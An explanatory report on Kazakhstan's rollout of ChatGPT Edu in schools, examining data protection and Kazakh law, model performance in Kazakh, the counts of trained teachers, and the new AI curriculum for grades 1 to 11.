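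A separate setting controls where the model processes data, and eligible customers can keep that processing in Europe, the United States or the Emirates. The Emirates option limits the workspace to the GPT-5.6 family of models, so a customer who chose it would give up the newest ones. No party to the Kazakh deal has announced whether the workspace is set to a particular region or, if so, which one.

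**Retention.** OpenAI says chats stay in the account by default until the user deletes them. A child's name in a chat could therefore remain there for years after the child leaves the school. In Edu workspaces the customer can set a shorter period, but the minimum is 90 days, according to OpenAI's entry in Slack's app directory. OpenAI removes deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. The Kazakh parties have not said what period they chose.

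OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* states that, by default, the company does not use data from ChatGPT Edu to train or improve its models. This is the strongest reason for a teacher to use the Edu account for school work. On a free account, she would have to opt out in the settings herself. Kazakh officials have drawn attention to that setting before. Kupbayeva reported this in *Kazakh Ministry reminds users of ChatGPT’s data privacy setting*, when the AI ministry's predecessor still handled the subject.

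Organizations can retrieve their members' ChatGPT Edu conversations through OpenAI's Compliance Platform, a service for auditing what members do. In October 2026, OpenAI introduced locked chats, which open only with a PIN or the device's security check. Locking a chat hides it from the user's history and from search, but it still appears in the compliance logs.

If Bilim Group, which the program's sponsor partly owns, had that level of access, it could read what teachers write about their pupils and employers. Nothing published suggests that it has this access, but the ministries could easily rule it out publicly. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI enterprise privacy*, a machine-written summary of OpenAI's terms, only a small group of authorized OpenAI employees can open conversations, and only for specific reasons. The summary is weaker evidence than the terms themselves.

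### What Kazakh law requires

Article 10 of Kazakhstan's November 2025 AI law covers personal data. According to the text in Заң және Құқық's *Article 10. Data protection and confidentiality of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, AI systems may operate if they meet data protection and confidentiality requirements. They may not unlawfully collect, store or spread personal data, and there must be measures against unauthorized access by third parties. OpenAI's encryption and access controls are relevant to the last requirement. The article sets no rule on where data must be kept, and it leaves the definition of "unlawful" to other legislation.

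Most of that legislation is the 2013 personal data law, which generally requires the consent of the person concerned or, for a child, of a parent or guardian. Schools presumably have consent for their own records, but a form a parent signed several years ago may not cover sending a child's work to an American company.

Article 12 of the law also requires those who hold personal data to keep it in a database in Kazakhstan. Article 16 allows transfers to countries that protect personal data, and in certain other cases, such as when the person has consented. The new Digital Code may have changed some of these details.

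How serious this is for ChatGPT Edu depends on how the two articles are read together. On a lenient reading, a school may send a copy abroad as long as the original stays in Kazakhstan. A pupil's grades would then pose little difficulty, because the original is in the school's electronic journal. A teacher's registration details would also pose little difficulty if BilimClass keeps them on a Kazakh server. But if a teacher describes a child's behavior in a chat without having recorded it elsewhere, the only record may be abroad. On a strict reading, even the copied grades would be a problem, and no workspace setting would solve it, because OpenAI has no storage region in Kazakhstan.

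Storing data in Kazakhstan would not by itself protect pupils. ISSAI, an AI institute at Nazarbayev University in Astana, states in its *Privacy policy* that it stores all data in the country, but the policy also lets it use data to develop and improve its products. Under its terms for ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI stores data abroad but does not train on it by default. A parent might reasonably care more about how a company uses an essay than about where it is stored, but the law requires attention to both.

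### The official claim of compliance

The government says the program is lawful. The January 2026 statement says that the workspace will "ensure compliance" with Kazakh legislation on information security and personal data protection. In the same statement, Madiyev, the AI minister, said that the program follows national education standards and security requirements. *OpenAI for Countries* (2026), an article on a Kazakh college's website, repeats the claim of legal compliance but cites the AI ministry's own announcement, so it is not independent confirmation.

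OpenAI encrypts data in storage and on the way to its servers. It has passed a SOC 2 audit, an independent examination of a company's security controls, and lists several certifications to ISO international standards. A pupil's data is therefore probably safer in ChatGPT Edu than in a teacher's free account. But a security audit does not test whether a school has parents' consent or whether the data may legally leave Kazakhstan. The only privacy laws OpenAI mentions by name are those of the European Union and California.

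The public cannot check the ministries' other assurances, because the ministries have not published a legal opinion, an audit of the Kazakh workspace or an explanation of how storing data abroad fits with Article 12. They may well have good answers, such as a special agreement with OpenAI or an instruction to teachers to keep pupils' data out of the service. The May decree also calls for protecting pupils' data, which gives the government a reason to publish those answers.

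Some of the missing facts would be easy to find. Anyone with an administrator's account can check the workspace settings for the storage region, if there is one. OpenAI also offers customers a data processing addendum, a contract that sets out how it may handle personal data on their behalf. If the Kazakh side has signed one, publishing it would show who is legally responsible for the data and what OpenAI may do with it. Until then, it is prudent for teachers to leave out pupils' names when they ask ChatGPT for the density lesson.

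## How well ChatGPT works in Kazakh

ChatGPT can summarize a text in Kazakh and answer most school-level questions. It seems to do much worse at writing natural-sounding Kazakh and answering questions about Kazakh history and customs. The published scores are incomplete and several come from older models, so they support these general conclusions better than any exact figure.

### Why Kazakh is harder for a language model

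The web has far less text in Kazakh than in English or Russian for a model to learn from. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models by having them translate English sentences into 29 other languages and back, then comparing the results with the originals. Translation quality closely followed each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. With the shares on a logarithmic scale, the correlation was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. English accounts for 41% of those pages, about 3,000 times Kyrgyz's share of 0.013%.

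Kazakh was not among the languages, but Kyrgyz is a close relative with similar grammar, so Kazakh probably has the same problem to some degree. The performance gap between rare and common languages has been shrinking as companies release new models.

Kazakh grammar adds to the difficulty. Where English uses separate words, Kazakh attaches suffixes to the end of a word, one after another. A teacher writing to parents might need the word оқушыларымыздың, "of our pupils", which has five parts:

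| Part | What it adds |
|---|---|
| оқу | studying |
| -шы | a person who does it (so оқушы is "pupil") |
| -лар | more than one |
| -ымыз | our |
| -дың | of |

The suffixes also change to fit the sounds around them. "Of our schools" is мектептеріміздің, which has the same three suffixes in the forms -тер, -іміз and -дің. One noun can have dozens of forms, and many of them are rare even in a large collection of text.

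The model receives the word as tokens rather than as these parts. A program called a tokenizer cuts all text into tokens, using a fixed list of fragments that were common in the text its developers built it from. If that text was mostly English, "pupils" is likely to be a single token, while a long Kazakh word becomes several, and a cut may fall in the middle of a suffix. The model can then receive the same suffix as different tokens in different words. Kazakh text also needs more tokens than English text with the same meaning, so it takes more computing to process, and less of it fits within the amount of text the model can handle at once.

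In *SozKZ*, Tukenov (2026) tried to avoid this by training small models from scratch on 9 billion tokens of Kazakh, with a tokenizer made for the language. His largest model answered 30.3% of questions on Kazakh culture correctly, close to the 32.0% of a Llama model from Meta that is nearly twice its size. A better tokenizer and purely Kazakh training may help a small model, but both scores are far too low for classroom use. ChatGPT's models are much larger and learn a lot from other languages that they can apply to Kazakh.

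### Scores on school questions

The most relevant test for schools is now rather old. *TUMLU* (Isbarov, Akhundjanova and colleagues, 2025) collected multiple-choice questions at middle- and high-school level in eight Turkic languages, including Kazakh, and tested models on up to 100 questions in each of seven subjects. GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT at the time, got 81.0% right in Kazakh. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 83.0%.

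Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96% in mathematics, 92% in biology and 88% in physics, but 78% in history and geography, 76% in Kazakh language and literature and 73% in chemistry. The mathematics score overstates the model's ability, because the Kazakh questions covered only middle-school topics. Today's models would probably do better in every subject. But choosing one of four answers is easier than writing a correct explanation for a 13-year-old, so even a very high score would not show whether teachers can rely on the worksheets.

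The gap between Kazakh and other languages is harder to measure. *Do LLMs Speak Kazakh* (2024) compared seven models on tasks that included middle-school mathematics, translation and spelling correction. The models did worse in Kazakh than on parallel tasks in English, and had more trouble generating text than choosing between given answers. GPT-4 did best. Isbarov and colleagues warn against comparing their own scores across languages because the questions differ in difficulty.

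There is even less evidence for Russian, which matters more in Kazakhstan's schools. The closest thing to a comparison from Kazakhstan is for a government chatbot, eGov AI. Elliott Ahn (2026), in *Kazakhstan Should Test eGov GPT in Kazakh and Russian*, describes official slides in which eGov AI had 84% accuracy on 2,475 questions in Kazakh. The "general version" had 86%, but the slides don't give its language or the number of questions. The two-point gap therefore can't be read as a gap between Kazakh and Russian, and the assistant wasn't ChatGPT.

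Ahn proposes a better way to test the assistant's successor, in which native speakers write the same realistic requests in Kazakh and Russian and several testers record whether each one leads to the right result. Schools could use the same method for lesson plans and marking criteria. It would be especially useful in the roughly half of schools that teach in both languages, where a teacher may need the same worksheet for a Kazakh class and a Russian class and cannot know in advance whether the two versions will be equally good.

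### Mistakes that matter in a lesson

A model that writes fluently may still be poor at proofreading. In a second test, Burkert and colleagues gave models difficult sentences in 30 languages and asked whether each one contained an error. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In most of their mistakes, the models accepted a sentence that was wrong. Linguists had chosen the sentences to trick models, so ordinary slips should be easier to find. But when a teacher asks ChatGPT to check a pupil's essay in Kazakh and it reports no errors, the essay may still contain some.

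ChatGPT can also get subject terms wrong in ways that a fluent reader might miss. The worksheet for the density lesson needs масса (mass), but in everyday Kazakh people often say салмақ (weight) instead. A worksheet that used салмақ would read naturally but blur a distinction that physics teachers have to explain.

AI systems have sometimes mistaken spoken Kazakh for Kyrgyz, Tatar or Turkish, according to Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *ChatGPT на казахском* (2026). Isbarov and colleagues found that when the models answered in Kazakh written in the Latin alphabet, language-detection software easily mistook the answers for Tatar, though the share of correct answers fell only slightly. This is a minor problem for now because schools mostly use Cyrillic.

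### The Qazaq Tili project with OpenAI

OpenAI is working with the International Society "Qazaq Tili", an association that promotes the language, to improve its models' Kazakh. The two signed an agreement in Washington on November 7, 2025, the day after the memorandum on licenses. They presented their first results in June 2026 and fuller ones on September 3.

The largest part is a collection of Kazakh text, which grew from over 10 billion tokens in June to 14 billion in September, more than one and a half times what Tukenov used to train his models. The texts cover several periods of the language, its use by Kazakhs abroad, and subjects such as science, law, medicine and children's content. Much of the material came from archives, museums and libraries, with their permission, according to *ChatGPT's Kazakh Language Push Shows Why AI Must Go Beyond English* (Dana Omirgazy, 2026). This material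 is probably more valuable than its size suggests, because text from archives is less likely to be in OpenAI's training data already. The developers filtered out personal information.

The project has built tools to turn scanned newspapers and textbooks into text. It also has 12,000 hours of audio, and by June people had transcribed 1,000 of those hours by hand. Its speech-to-text models were over 92% accurate in June and 98% accurate in September. These are the project's own models, so a teacher who dictates to ChatGPT in Kazakh may get worse results.

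The third part is a set of tests written in Kazakh from the start, which avoids the stilted wording and foreign assumptions of translated tests. It covers nine areas, including grammar, proverbs, safety and ethnography. The project has published some scores:

| Area | Score | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation of children's literature | 89.22% | not named | Kazakhstanskaya Pravda |
| Literary translation | 86.46% | not named | Kazakhstanskaya Pravda |
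| Academic translation | 85.81% | not named | Kazakhstanskaya Pravda |
| Reading comprehension | 76.89% | not named | Kazakhstanskaya Pravda |
| Grammar | 72.24% | not named | Kazakhstanskaya Pravda |
| Proverbs and idioms | 71.90% | not named | Kazakhstanskaya Pravda |
| Natural-sounding Kazakh | 23.08% | not named | Kazakhstanskaya Pravda |
| History, traditions and culture (500 questions) | 35.92% | GPT-5.6 Terra | Qazinform |

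The first seven scores date from June and are presumably for an OpenAI model, since the association presented them at a meeting with the company. The high translation scores are limited evidence of how well the model writes Kazakh, because the literary test goes from Kazakh into English and so mostly measures how well the model reads Kazakh.

The naturalness score is alarming but hard to interpret without knowing the scoring method. It could mean that native speakers found fewer than a quarter of the answers natural. If the test was multiple choice with four options, the model did no better than guessing. Either way, teachers will probably need to rewrite some sentences before giving a text to pupils.

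Only the last row has a named model, and the name comes from Qazinform's *AI trained in Kazakh language and culture to help preserve historical heritage* (2026). The figure can't be a simple count of correct answers, because 35.92% of 500 is 179.6. It may be an average over several attempts, or the test may give partial credit.

It is also far below what other researchers found. In *Introducing Cultural Knowledge in Language Models*, Maxutov, Arystanbekov and colleagues tested 36 models on Kazakh customs, beliefs, cuisine and household life, using questions drawn from 11 books and a digital archive. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored up to 80%. GPT-5.6 Terra is newer than GPT-5, so it is unlikely to know less. The 500 questions are probably either harder or not multiple choice. Even at 80%, one answer in five is wrong, so history teachers have reason to be careful.

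News coverage has claimed more than these results show. Astana TV headlined a 2026 article *Енді Chat Gpt қазақ тілінде қатесіз жауап береді* ("Now ChatGPT answers in Kazakh without errors"). In the article, however, the association's president, Rauan Kenzhekhanuly, says that "we" are retraining ChatGPT with the new data and that it *should* be able to answer questions on Kazakh culture, religion and history without inventing things. Neither side has announced which model will first include the data or published before-and-after scores.

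Those scores would be more convincing if they came from someone outside the project. Kenzhekhanuly also founded Bilim Group, which connects schools to ChatGPT Edu, so he has an interest in good results. The association has still published some very poor ones. It also plans to give the tests to academics, who could run them on other companies' models. But questions that circulate freely tend to end up in training data along with their answers, which inflates models' scores. Burkert and colleagues keep their test questions private for this reason. The association could release part of the set and keep the rest private.

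### KazLLM and AlemLLM

Kazakhstan also has its own language models. The AI institute ISSAI made KazLLM by further training Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. KazLLM has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Its license prohibits commercial use. ISSAI (2026) says it built KazLLM because language models are becoming basic digital infrastructure, and countries that master them will shape their own digital future.

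KazLLM isn't fully independent of American companies, though. It is built on Llama, and its developers used GPT-4o to translate training data, according to Astana Hub's *KazLLM project in 2024*. Any unnatural Kazakh that GPT-4o produced may therefore have passed into KazLLM. The whole training collection had 150 billion tokens in Kazakh, Russian, English and Turkish. Astana Hub, which backs KazLLM, reports that the model clearly beat open models in Kazakh and was "approaching OpenAI's performance".

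AlemLLM is larger, with 247 billion parameters, but it uses only 22 billion at a time to save computing. Astana Hub released it for anyone to use, and Madiyev, now the AI minister, hoped it would speed up the use of AI in education and other fields, according to The Astana Times' *AlemLLM Kazakh Language Model Now Publicly Available*. So far its best-known use is in government, as one of several models behind eGov GPT, the assistant that helps people with about 50 public services.

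On questions about Kazakh culture, GPT-5 did considerably better without any special training than Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, did after further training. Maxutov and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on general multilingual data and then on their Kazakh culture questions, which raised its score from 39.51% to 64.54%, a large improvement for a fairly small model. Local models could still plausibly be better on local subjects, and one user from Kyzylorda told The Times of Central Asia that KazLLM handles Kazakh culture and traditions better than ChatGPT, but the test results are less favorable.

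Neither KazLLM nor AlemLLM seems to have a role in schools comparable to ChatGPT's. NITEC, the state information technology company, describes KazLLM as a model for government services and digital platforms, and AlemLLM as one for analysis, text generation and government services. The Times of Central Asia reports that ChatGPT and Gemini are also far more popular with the public. The local models may still be useful to schools as a fallback, or for handling pupils' data that has to stay in Kazakhstan, since an institution can run an open model on its own servers.

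### The growth of Kazakh on ChatGPT

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said on a podcast that Azerbaijani and Kazakh were the fastest-growing languages among ChatGPT consumers, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakh, Azerbaijani Emerge as Fastest-Growing Languages on ChatGPT* (2026). She did not give a growth rate, a time period or the number of people who use ChatGPT in Kazakh.

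Without those numbers, the ranking may reflect little more than a low starting point. For example, a language that goes from 100,000 users to 300,000 has grown by 200%, while one that goes from 20 million to 25 million has grown by 25% but gained 25 times as many people. *Казахский язык вошел в число самых быстрорастущих в ChatGPT* (Басенова, 2026) reports that Friar also partly attributed fast growth in Africa to a low base.

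The ranking also leaves out ChatGPT Edu, and growth is at best indirect evidence of quality. People may write to ChatGPT in Kazakh more often because its answers have improved, or because more Kazakh speakers, some perhaps outside Kazakhstan, have heard of it. OpenAI has told officials that people in Kazakhstan use ChatGPT most for practical guidance (32.8%) and for writing and editing (25%), but these figures combine all languages. For schools, it would be more useful to compare the share of ChatGPT Edu conversations in Kazakh with the share of teachers who teach in Kazakh. If the first share were much lower, that would suggest that teachers switch to Russian to get better answers.

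## How teachers are being trained to use AI

The Ministry of Education reports that most teachers have had some training in AI. More than 350,000 had completed it by June 2026, according to *AI to enter Kazakh schools from 2026 in push for digital transformation* (Khassenkhanova, 2026). That is about 86% of the country's 406,000 school teachers, or 64% of the workforce if the 350,000 also includes kindergarten and college staff. The ministry has published much less about what they learned.

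### What the 350,000 figure covers

The figure counts only teachers who have finished their training, but it is less clear what that training covered. El.kz's *How AI to be integrated into Kazakhstan's schools* describes the subject as applying AI in teaching. Silk Way TV's *AI to be introduced in Kazakh schools starting September 1* gives the same number for courses on "the use of digital technologies, including the integration of AI assistants", a broader description that might include a general computing course with one session on chatbots.

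Kazakhstan's Ministry of Education has an official list of professional development courses for teachers, *Перечень образовательных программ курсов повышения квалификации*, with more than 100 approved programs from 2023 alone. The providers include universities, charities, private companies and Orleu, the ministry's training center. One of Orleu's programs that year was about using digital resources to teach school subjects.

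The ministry doesn't give a starting date for the count. The total probably includes the 200,000 people who had finished the free national course by September 2025, which would leave about 150,000 for the following nine months. That pace is plausible, but the count could also start earlier. bilimland.kz's *Основы искусственного интеллекта в образовательном процессе*, a draft syllabus from about 2024, mentions two approved courses on AI from 2023 and two from 2024.

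A government target from July 2026 suggests that many of the courses were short. The ministry wants professional development courses to reach 90% of teachers by 2028, according to primeminister.kz's *К заседанию Правительства Республики Казахстан от 1 июля 2026 г* (2026). That would be a very modest goal for courses of every kind if 86% had already completed one on AI alone. Most likely, the target covers only longer, formal courses, while the 350,000 includes people who took a brief one online. The target may also apply to a different group, since it appears in a passage about preschools and primary schools.

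This figure is easy to confuse with an older one. The U.S. Commerce Department's *Education Services and Technologies* reports that over 350,000 Kazakh teachers were receiving training in IT and "cyber-pedagogy". It describes the move to online lessons during the COVID-19 pandemic, so those teachers were learning about computers and remote teaching. The match is probably a coincidence, made more likely because both programs aimed to train nearly all teachers.

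### The free national course

Orleu launched the free course with UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, shortly before the 2025–26 school year. It adapted international material for Kazakhstan. Teachers register on Orleu's website and study online at any time. They learn to write prompts (requests typed into a chatbot), plan lessons, and make tests, illustrations and other materials, according to Tengrinews' *Teachers in Kazakhstan have started being trained in AI*. The course also covers the ethics of using AI.

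The announcements don't give the course's length or languages or mention a final test. The course seems to be short, since about 100,000 people enrolled in the first week and nearly half had certificates by the end of it. Some teachers may have spent much of a week on it before lessons began, but it is hard to believe that almost 50,000 did.

By September 11, 2025, the number of completions had passed 200,000, and just over 140,000 teachers had certificates. The Astana Times does not explain the difference. The certificate figure refers to the start of the school year, so it may be a few days older. Orleu may also have needed time to issue the rest, or some people may have worked through the lessons without meeting the requirements for a certificate.

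Most participants were primary school teachers, which is useful because the first classroom pilot is in grade 4. Participation rates were highest in the city of Shymkent and in the Turkistan and Zhambyl regions, all in the south.

### Longer courses and workshops

The Bilim Land draft describes a fuller online course for school teachers, which would last 40 academic hours of 45 minutes each, or 30 hours in total. Teachers would spend 8 academic hours on the basics of AI and its ethics, 12 on tools, 9 on using AI in lessons, 10 on critical thinking and information literacy, and 1 on a test. More than half of the time would go to practical work, such as making interactive exercises and analyzing pupils' results.

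Nothing links this draft to the official totals, and parts of it are out of date. It lists marking among the routine tasks that AI can automate, but the ministry now requires the teacher to give the final grade. Other courses will also go out of date. For example, one that taught teachers to build custom GPTs in 2025 would already need a new chapter on plugins.

Some training is for particular groups:

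- **Heads of schools and colleges.** Nazarbayev University and the Ministry of Education have an eight-month program on innovation and AI, with projects and case studies, according to Nazarbayev University's *NU Launches Leadership Courses for School and College Directors*.
- **Computing teachers.** In the northern region of Kostanay, university staff held workshops where teachers tried out current AI tools, as Baitursynuly University's *Shaping AI Thinking in Educators* describes.
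- **Teachers in the pilot schools.** The ministry planned special courses for summer 2026 on digital teaching methods and on using AI during a lesson, according to El.kz.

The program for heads may have more effect than its size suggests. A head who understands the tool can decide sensibly who should get one of the school's few licenses and give those people time to learn. But an eight-month program is a long commitment and would be hard to extend to the heads of 8,000 schools.

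### Training for ChatGPT Edu

According to the January 2026 statement on the licenses, users would receive regular training, in cooperation with OpenAI specialists, starting that month. By May 20, over 84,000 educators in Kazakhstan had completed what OpenAI calls "AI-readiness training". The company does not describe the training's content, its length or any test. It also doesn't say whether the figure covers the sessions promised in January, an online course or both.

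OpenAI's total of 84,000 equals about half of the 162,800 people in schools, colleges, kindergartens and universities who get licenses under the agreement. OpenAI may have counted mainly license holders, which would explain why its total is only a quarter of the ministry's. In that case, the number would show how well the program prepares people for the tool it gives them. It would not show this if OpenAI counted anyone who took a particular course, with or without a license, which is also possible.

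Suleimenova, the education minister, has also discussed teacher training with Valerie Focke and other OpenAI staff, according to the Kazakh Ministry of Education's *Minister of Education Discusses the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Education*. OpenAI's work in Estonia gives some idea of how more hands-on support could work. More than 150 people there joined a hackathon, an event where teams build software in a short time. About 30 teams worked with OpenAI mentors to make classroom tools, including one that gives feedback in mathematics. A hackathon can produce tools for other teachers to try, but it reaches far fewer people than an online course.

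The best-documented event for universities is the seminar of June 3, 2026. Its host, the International Educational Corporation, reports that participants discussed how to bring ChatGPT Edu into teaching and how students, teachers and administrators could use it. The host does not mention a test or certificate, and one day was probably more useful for introducing the platform than for practicing with it. The universities' representatives would then have had to pass on what they learned to about 38,000 colleagues.

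Dinara Shcheglova, the deputy minister of science and higher education, said that 54% of university academic staff had completed AI training, according to *By 2026, every university lecturer in Kazakhstan will have mastered artificial intelligence* (2026). That would be around 20,500 people, but only 7,757 of them had finished certified courses. She promised full coverage "next year". She probably spoke in 2025, since the headline sets the goal for 2026, although the page is dated May 2026.

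### Why the totals can't be added

| Group | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| National course, first week | about 100,000 | enrollments | Tengrinews |
| National course, September 2025 | over 140,000 | certificates | The Astana Times |
| National course, September 2025 | over 200,000 | completions | The Astana Times |
| All teacher training in AI, June 2026 | over 350,000 | completions | Khassenkhanova |
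| AI-readiness training, May 2026 | over 84,000 | completions | OpenAI |
| University staff, probably 2025 | 54%, or about 20,500 | completions | *By 2026, every university lecturer in Kazakhstan will have mastered artificial intelligence* |
| University staff, probably 2025 | 7,757 | completions of certified courses | *By 2026, every university lecturer in Kazakhstan will have mastered artificial intelligence* |

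The three largest completion figures alone add up to 634,000. That is more than the roughly 582,000 people who work in kindergartens or teach in schools, colleges and universities, so many people must have been counted more than once. For example, a primary teacher who finished the national course in August 2025, learned to use ChatGPT Edu in February and took a pilot-school course in the summer would be in several totals.

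If the ministry's 350,000 teachers are all different people and include those who took the national course, the ministry and OpenAI have together trained between 350,000 and 434,000 teachers. The total is probably near the lower end, because the same teachers were the obvious candidates for both kinds of training.

The 350,000 figure may count some people more than once. Kazakh officials sometimes report certificates, and one person can earn several. The AI-Sana program had issued more than 703,000 certificates by September 2026, according to Astana TV's *Қазақстанда ЖИ-ді дамыту жағдайында кадр даярлау жүйесінің жаңа моделі қалыптасуда* (2026). That is more than the number of university students in the country. Only a little over 100,000 students had completed the program's in-depth training. The Ministry of Education describes its own figure as a number of teachers, so it may have removed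 the duplicates. It would help if the ministry confirmed this and published the totals by course and year.

### What a certificate shows

A certificate is fair evidence that a teacher has seen what a chatbot can do and has heard the basic rules, but it is much weaker evidence of how she works in the classroom. An online test can cover what a good prompt should contain, but it can't easily show whether she will properly check marks suggested by a chatbot when she is tired. Current models could also answer most questions in an introductory test about AI, so a certificate from an unsupervised course doesn't prove that its holder knew the answers.

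Only 38% of the university staff whom the ministry counted as trained had finished a certified course, which is another reason for caution. If the proportion in schools were similar, which nobody has shown, about 130,000 of the 350,000 would have completed one. The rate seems to be much higher for the national course, where at least 70% of those who finished had a certificate by September 2025. But that course also seems to be short, and a certificate that is easy to get is weaker evidence of skill.

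Neither the ministry nor OpenAI has published an assessment of what Kazakh teachers learned. OpenAI reports that nine in ten educators it surveyed found ChatGPT Edu useful for work, but this does not show whether they notice its mistakes.

The organizers could test fairly cheaply whether the course makes teachers better at checking materials for errors. They could give several hundred teachers a worksheet, an answer key and a set of suggested marks, all with a few deliberate errors, and ask them to correct everything in half an hour. Half of the teachers, chosen at random, would take the test before the course and the rest after it, and the organizers would compare the results. Teachers of physics and of Kazakh would need different materials because different errors matter in each subject, and the test should be in the language they teach in.

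### Time and choice

Training has to save teachers more time than it takes. A teacher who took a 30-hour course like Bilim Land's and then saved one hour a week with ChatGPT would need 30 working weeks, most of a school year, to recover the time. Teachers would recover the time spent on a short online course much sooner, which is a good reason to start with one, even if it teaches less.

It is difficult to tell from the published figures how free teachers were to refuse the national course. Registration is open and free, which suggests that the course is voluntary, but first-week enrollments equaled about a quarter of the number of school teachers in the country. Interest among teachers could explain some of this. Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *Учителя готовы к переменам* ("Teachers are ready for change", 2026) reports on a survey of 7,223 teachers in 20 regions. School heads and regional officials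 may also have told their staff to sign up, especially in the southern regions where participation was highest.

Nearly all accounts of the courses come from the ministry or the organizations that run them, so they are unlikely to include many complaints. Tokayev criticized the demands on teachers in August, but he was talking about other tasks, and officials have not publicly answered any specific complaint about AI training. The closest thing to a reply came in March, before any such dispute, when El.kz wrote that ChatGPT Edu should enter teachers' practice gradually, "without the feeling that it was forced upon them overnight".

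The May decree requires an action plan for 2026–2029 that must include teacher training, Kemelova reported. The government could be more precise in that plan by setting a minimum number of practical hours and specifying whether teachers may study during paid working time.

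## What pupils are now taught about AI

From the 2026–27 school year, Kazakhstan's "Digital Literacy" subject for grades 1 to 4 becomes "Digital Literacy and Artificial Intelligence", and "Informatics", for grades 5 to 11, becomes "Informatics and Artificial Intelligence". The Ministry of Education also added sections on AI and 43 learning goals, according to a ministry text that Astana TV published on August 6, 2026. Pupils will learn about AI within these existing subjects, although Radio Azattyq reported the same day that schools would teach it "as a subject".

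A year earlier, schools had begun adding what primeminister.kz (2025) calls "elements" of AI to the same two subjects, so it is fair to ask how much is new apart from the names. Raushan Bapisheva, a senior researcher at the ministry's National Academy of Education, said in Kazakhstanskaya Pravda, "We are not just changing the names of subjects," and pointed to the new sections and goals. These support her claim, although 43 goals over eleven grades come to only about four a year, and some of them are about online safety in general.

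### Content by age group

| Grades | Sections with AI content | Goals | Average per grade | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Media Literacy and AI | 17 | 4.3 | Astana TV |
| 5–9 | Computational Thinking and Programming; Health, Safety and AI | 14 | 2.8 | Astana TV |
| 10–11 | Data Management and AI | 12 | 6 | Astana TV |

The ministry's text only summarizes the goals by topic, so the classroom tasks described here are illustrations, not official exercises.

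Pupils in grades 1 to 4 learn about AI through simple examples from everyday life. They also learn the basics of digital safety, protecting personal data and behaving responsibly online. A second-grader might look at photographs that a computer has labeled "cat" or "dog" and work out why it mislabeled a black cat after being trained only on white cats. For personal data, the class could decide which facts about an imaginary child are safe to type into a chatbot, such as her favorite color, and which aren't, such as her address. Neither task needs a computer, which is useful with children who are still learning to read.

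Pupils in grades 5 to 9 learn to use AI tools in their studies, write "competent" prompts and evaluate the results critically. Suppose a sixth-grader asks a chatbot to "write about the Aral Sea". She will probably get a long, general text. If she asks for five sentences on why the sea shrank, with the names of the two rivers that fed it, she gets something she can check. She would then look up the Syr Darya and the Amu Darya in an atlas and find a second source for the cause.

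The goals for this age also cover cybersecurity and academic honesty. Honesty may be the hardest to teach consistently, because pupils need to know what counts as cheating. The ministry has been developing uniform rules on this for schools and colleges, according to El.kz. Until schools have them, teachers may grade the same work differently, for example when a pupil hands in an outline from ChatGPT.

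In grades 10 and 11, the emphasis shifts to how AI works and how to apply it. The curriculum covers the basics of machine learning, neural networks, data analysis and applied cryptography. In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. A neural network does this with many simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds the results.

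A pupil can do the arithmetic for one unit by hand. Suppose the unit detects spam by giving a link a weight of 2 and each exclamation mark a weight of 0.5, and flags any message that scores above 2.5. A message with one link and two exclamation marks scores 3, so the unit flags it. If the message wasn't spam, training lowers those weights slightly and moves on to the next example. Training a real network adjusts a great many such units in much the same way.

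The 43 goals include applied cryptography, the use of codes to protect things like bank payments. Cryptography isn't AI, which is another reason not to read the goals as 43 lessons on AI.

One drawback of teaching neural networks after grade 9 is that many pupils have left school by then. They will have learned to use AI and question its answers, which is probably more useful for most people than knowing why it makes mistakes. Some may learn the reasons for those mistakes later at vocational college.

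All eleven grades also started the program at once. This year's tenth-graders go straight to machine learning without having studied the material for earlier grades, apart from whatever their school covered in 2025–26. The first pupils to follow the whole program as designed would be today's first-graders, who reach grade 11 in 2036, but the ministry will almost certainly have rewritten it by then.

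### Lesson time

The ministry has announced new goals but no extra lessons, so AI most likely has to share the existing lesson time with other parts of the subject, such as programming.

Primary pupils get little of that time. A 2022 ministry study plan for primary pupils taught at home in Russian gives Digital Literacy half an hour a week in grade 1 and one hour a week in grades 2 to 4, or 125.5 hours over four years. The plan for 2026–27 may differ, and pupils who attend school may have different hours. With similar figures, each of the 17 primary goals would get about seven hours if the class did nothing else, and much less in practice.

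The clearest criticism of the time allotted to AI predates the curriculum change. Koishybai (2025), writing in a journal of Abai Kazakh National Pedagogical University, argues that the 16 hours for AI in the informatics program of Astana's schools are too few to combine theory and practice systematically. He was proposing his own model for teaching AI, so he had a reason to find the existing one lacking, but his point is plausible. Training even a small model involves collecting data, cleaning it, running the program and working out what went wrong, which can easily take a class several lessons. His objection still applies to the 43 goals unless the hours have increased with them.

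The AI content shares the timetable with other new courses. In the newspaper Vremya, Shpakov (*Учить по-новому*, 2026) reports that grades 5 to 7 now have a compulsory course on the constitution, grades 8 to 11 one called "Law and Order", and grades 5 to 11 one on personal safety. An eighth-grader therefore has two new courses as well as the AI content. The ministry has also abolished shortened versions of the study plan so that every pupil can take every subject, which should help any pupils whose schools had cut back on informatics.

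### Learning about AI and learning with it

Announcements about Kazakhstan's schools often group learning about AI with using AI to learn other subjects. A pupil who calculates a spam score is learning about AI. If a program gives her extra fractions problems based on her mistakes, she is using AI to learn maths and may not know how the program works.

The new curriculum mostly requires teaching about AI. It includes some teaching with AI in grades 5 to 9, where pupils have to practice writing prompts for AI tools and judging the answers. Matvyienko writes in *Kazakhstan Adds AI to School Computer Science Classes* that the aim is for them to use AI effectively, responsibly and with an understanding of its limits. None of the 43 goals, as the ministry summarizes them, requires a mathematics or history teacher to use AI in lessons.

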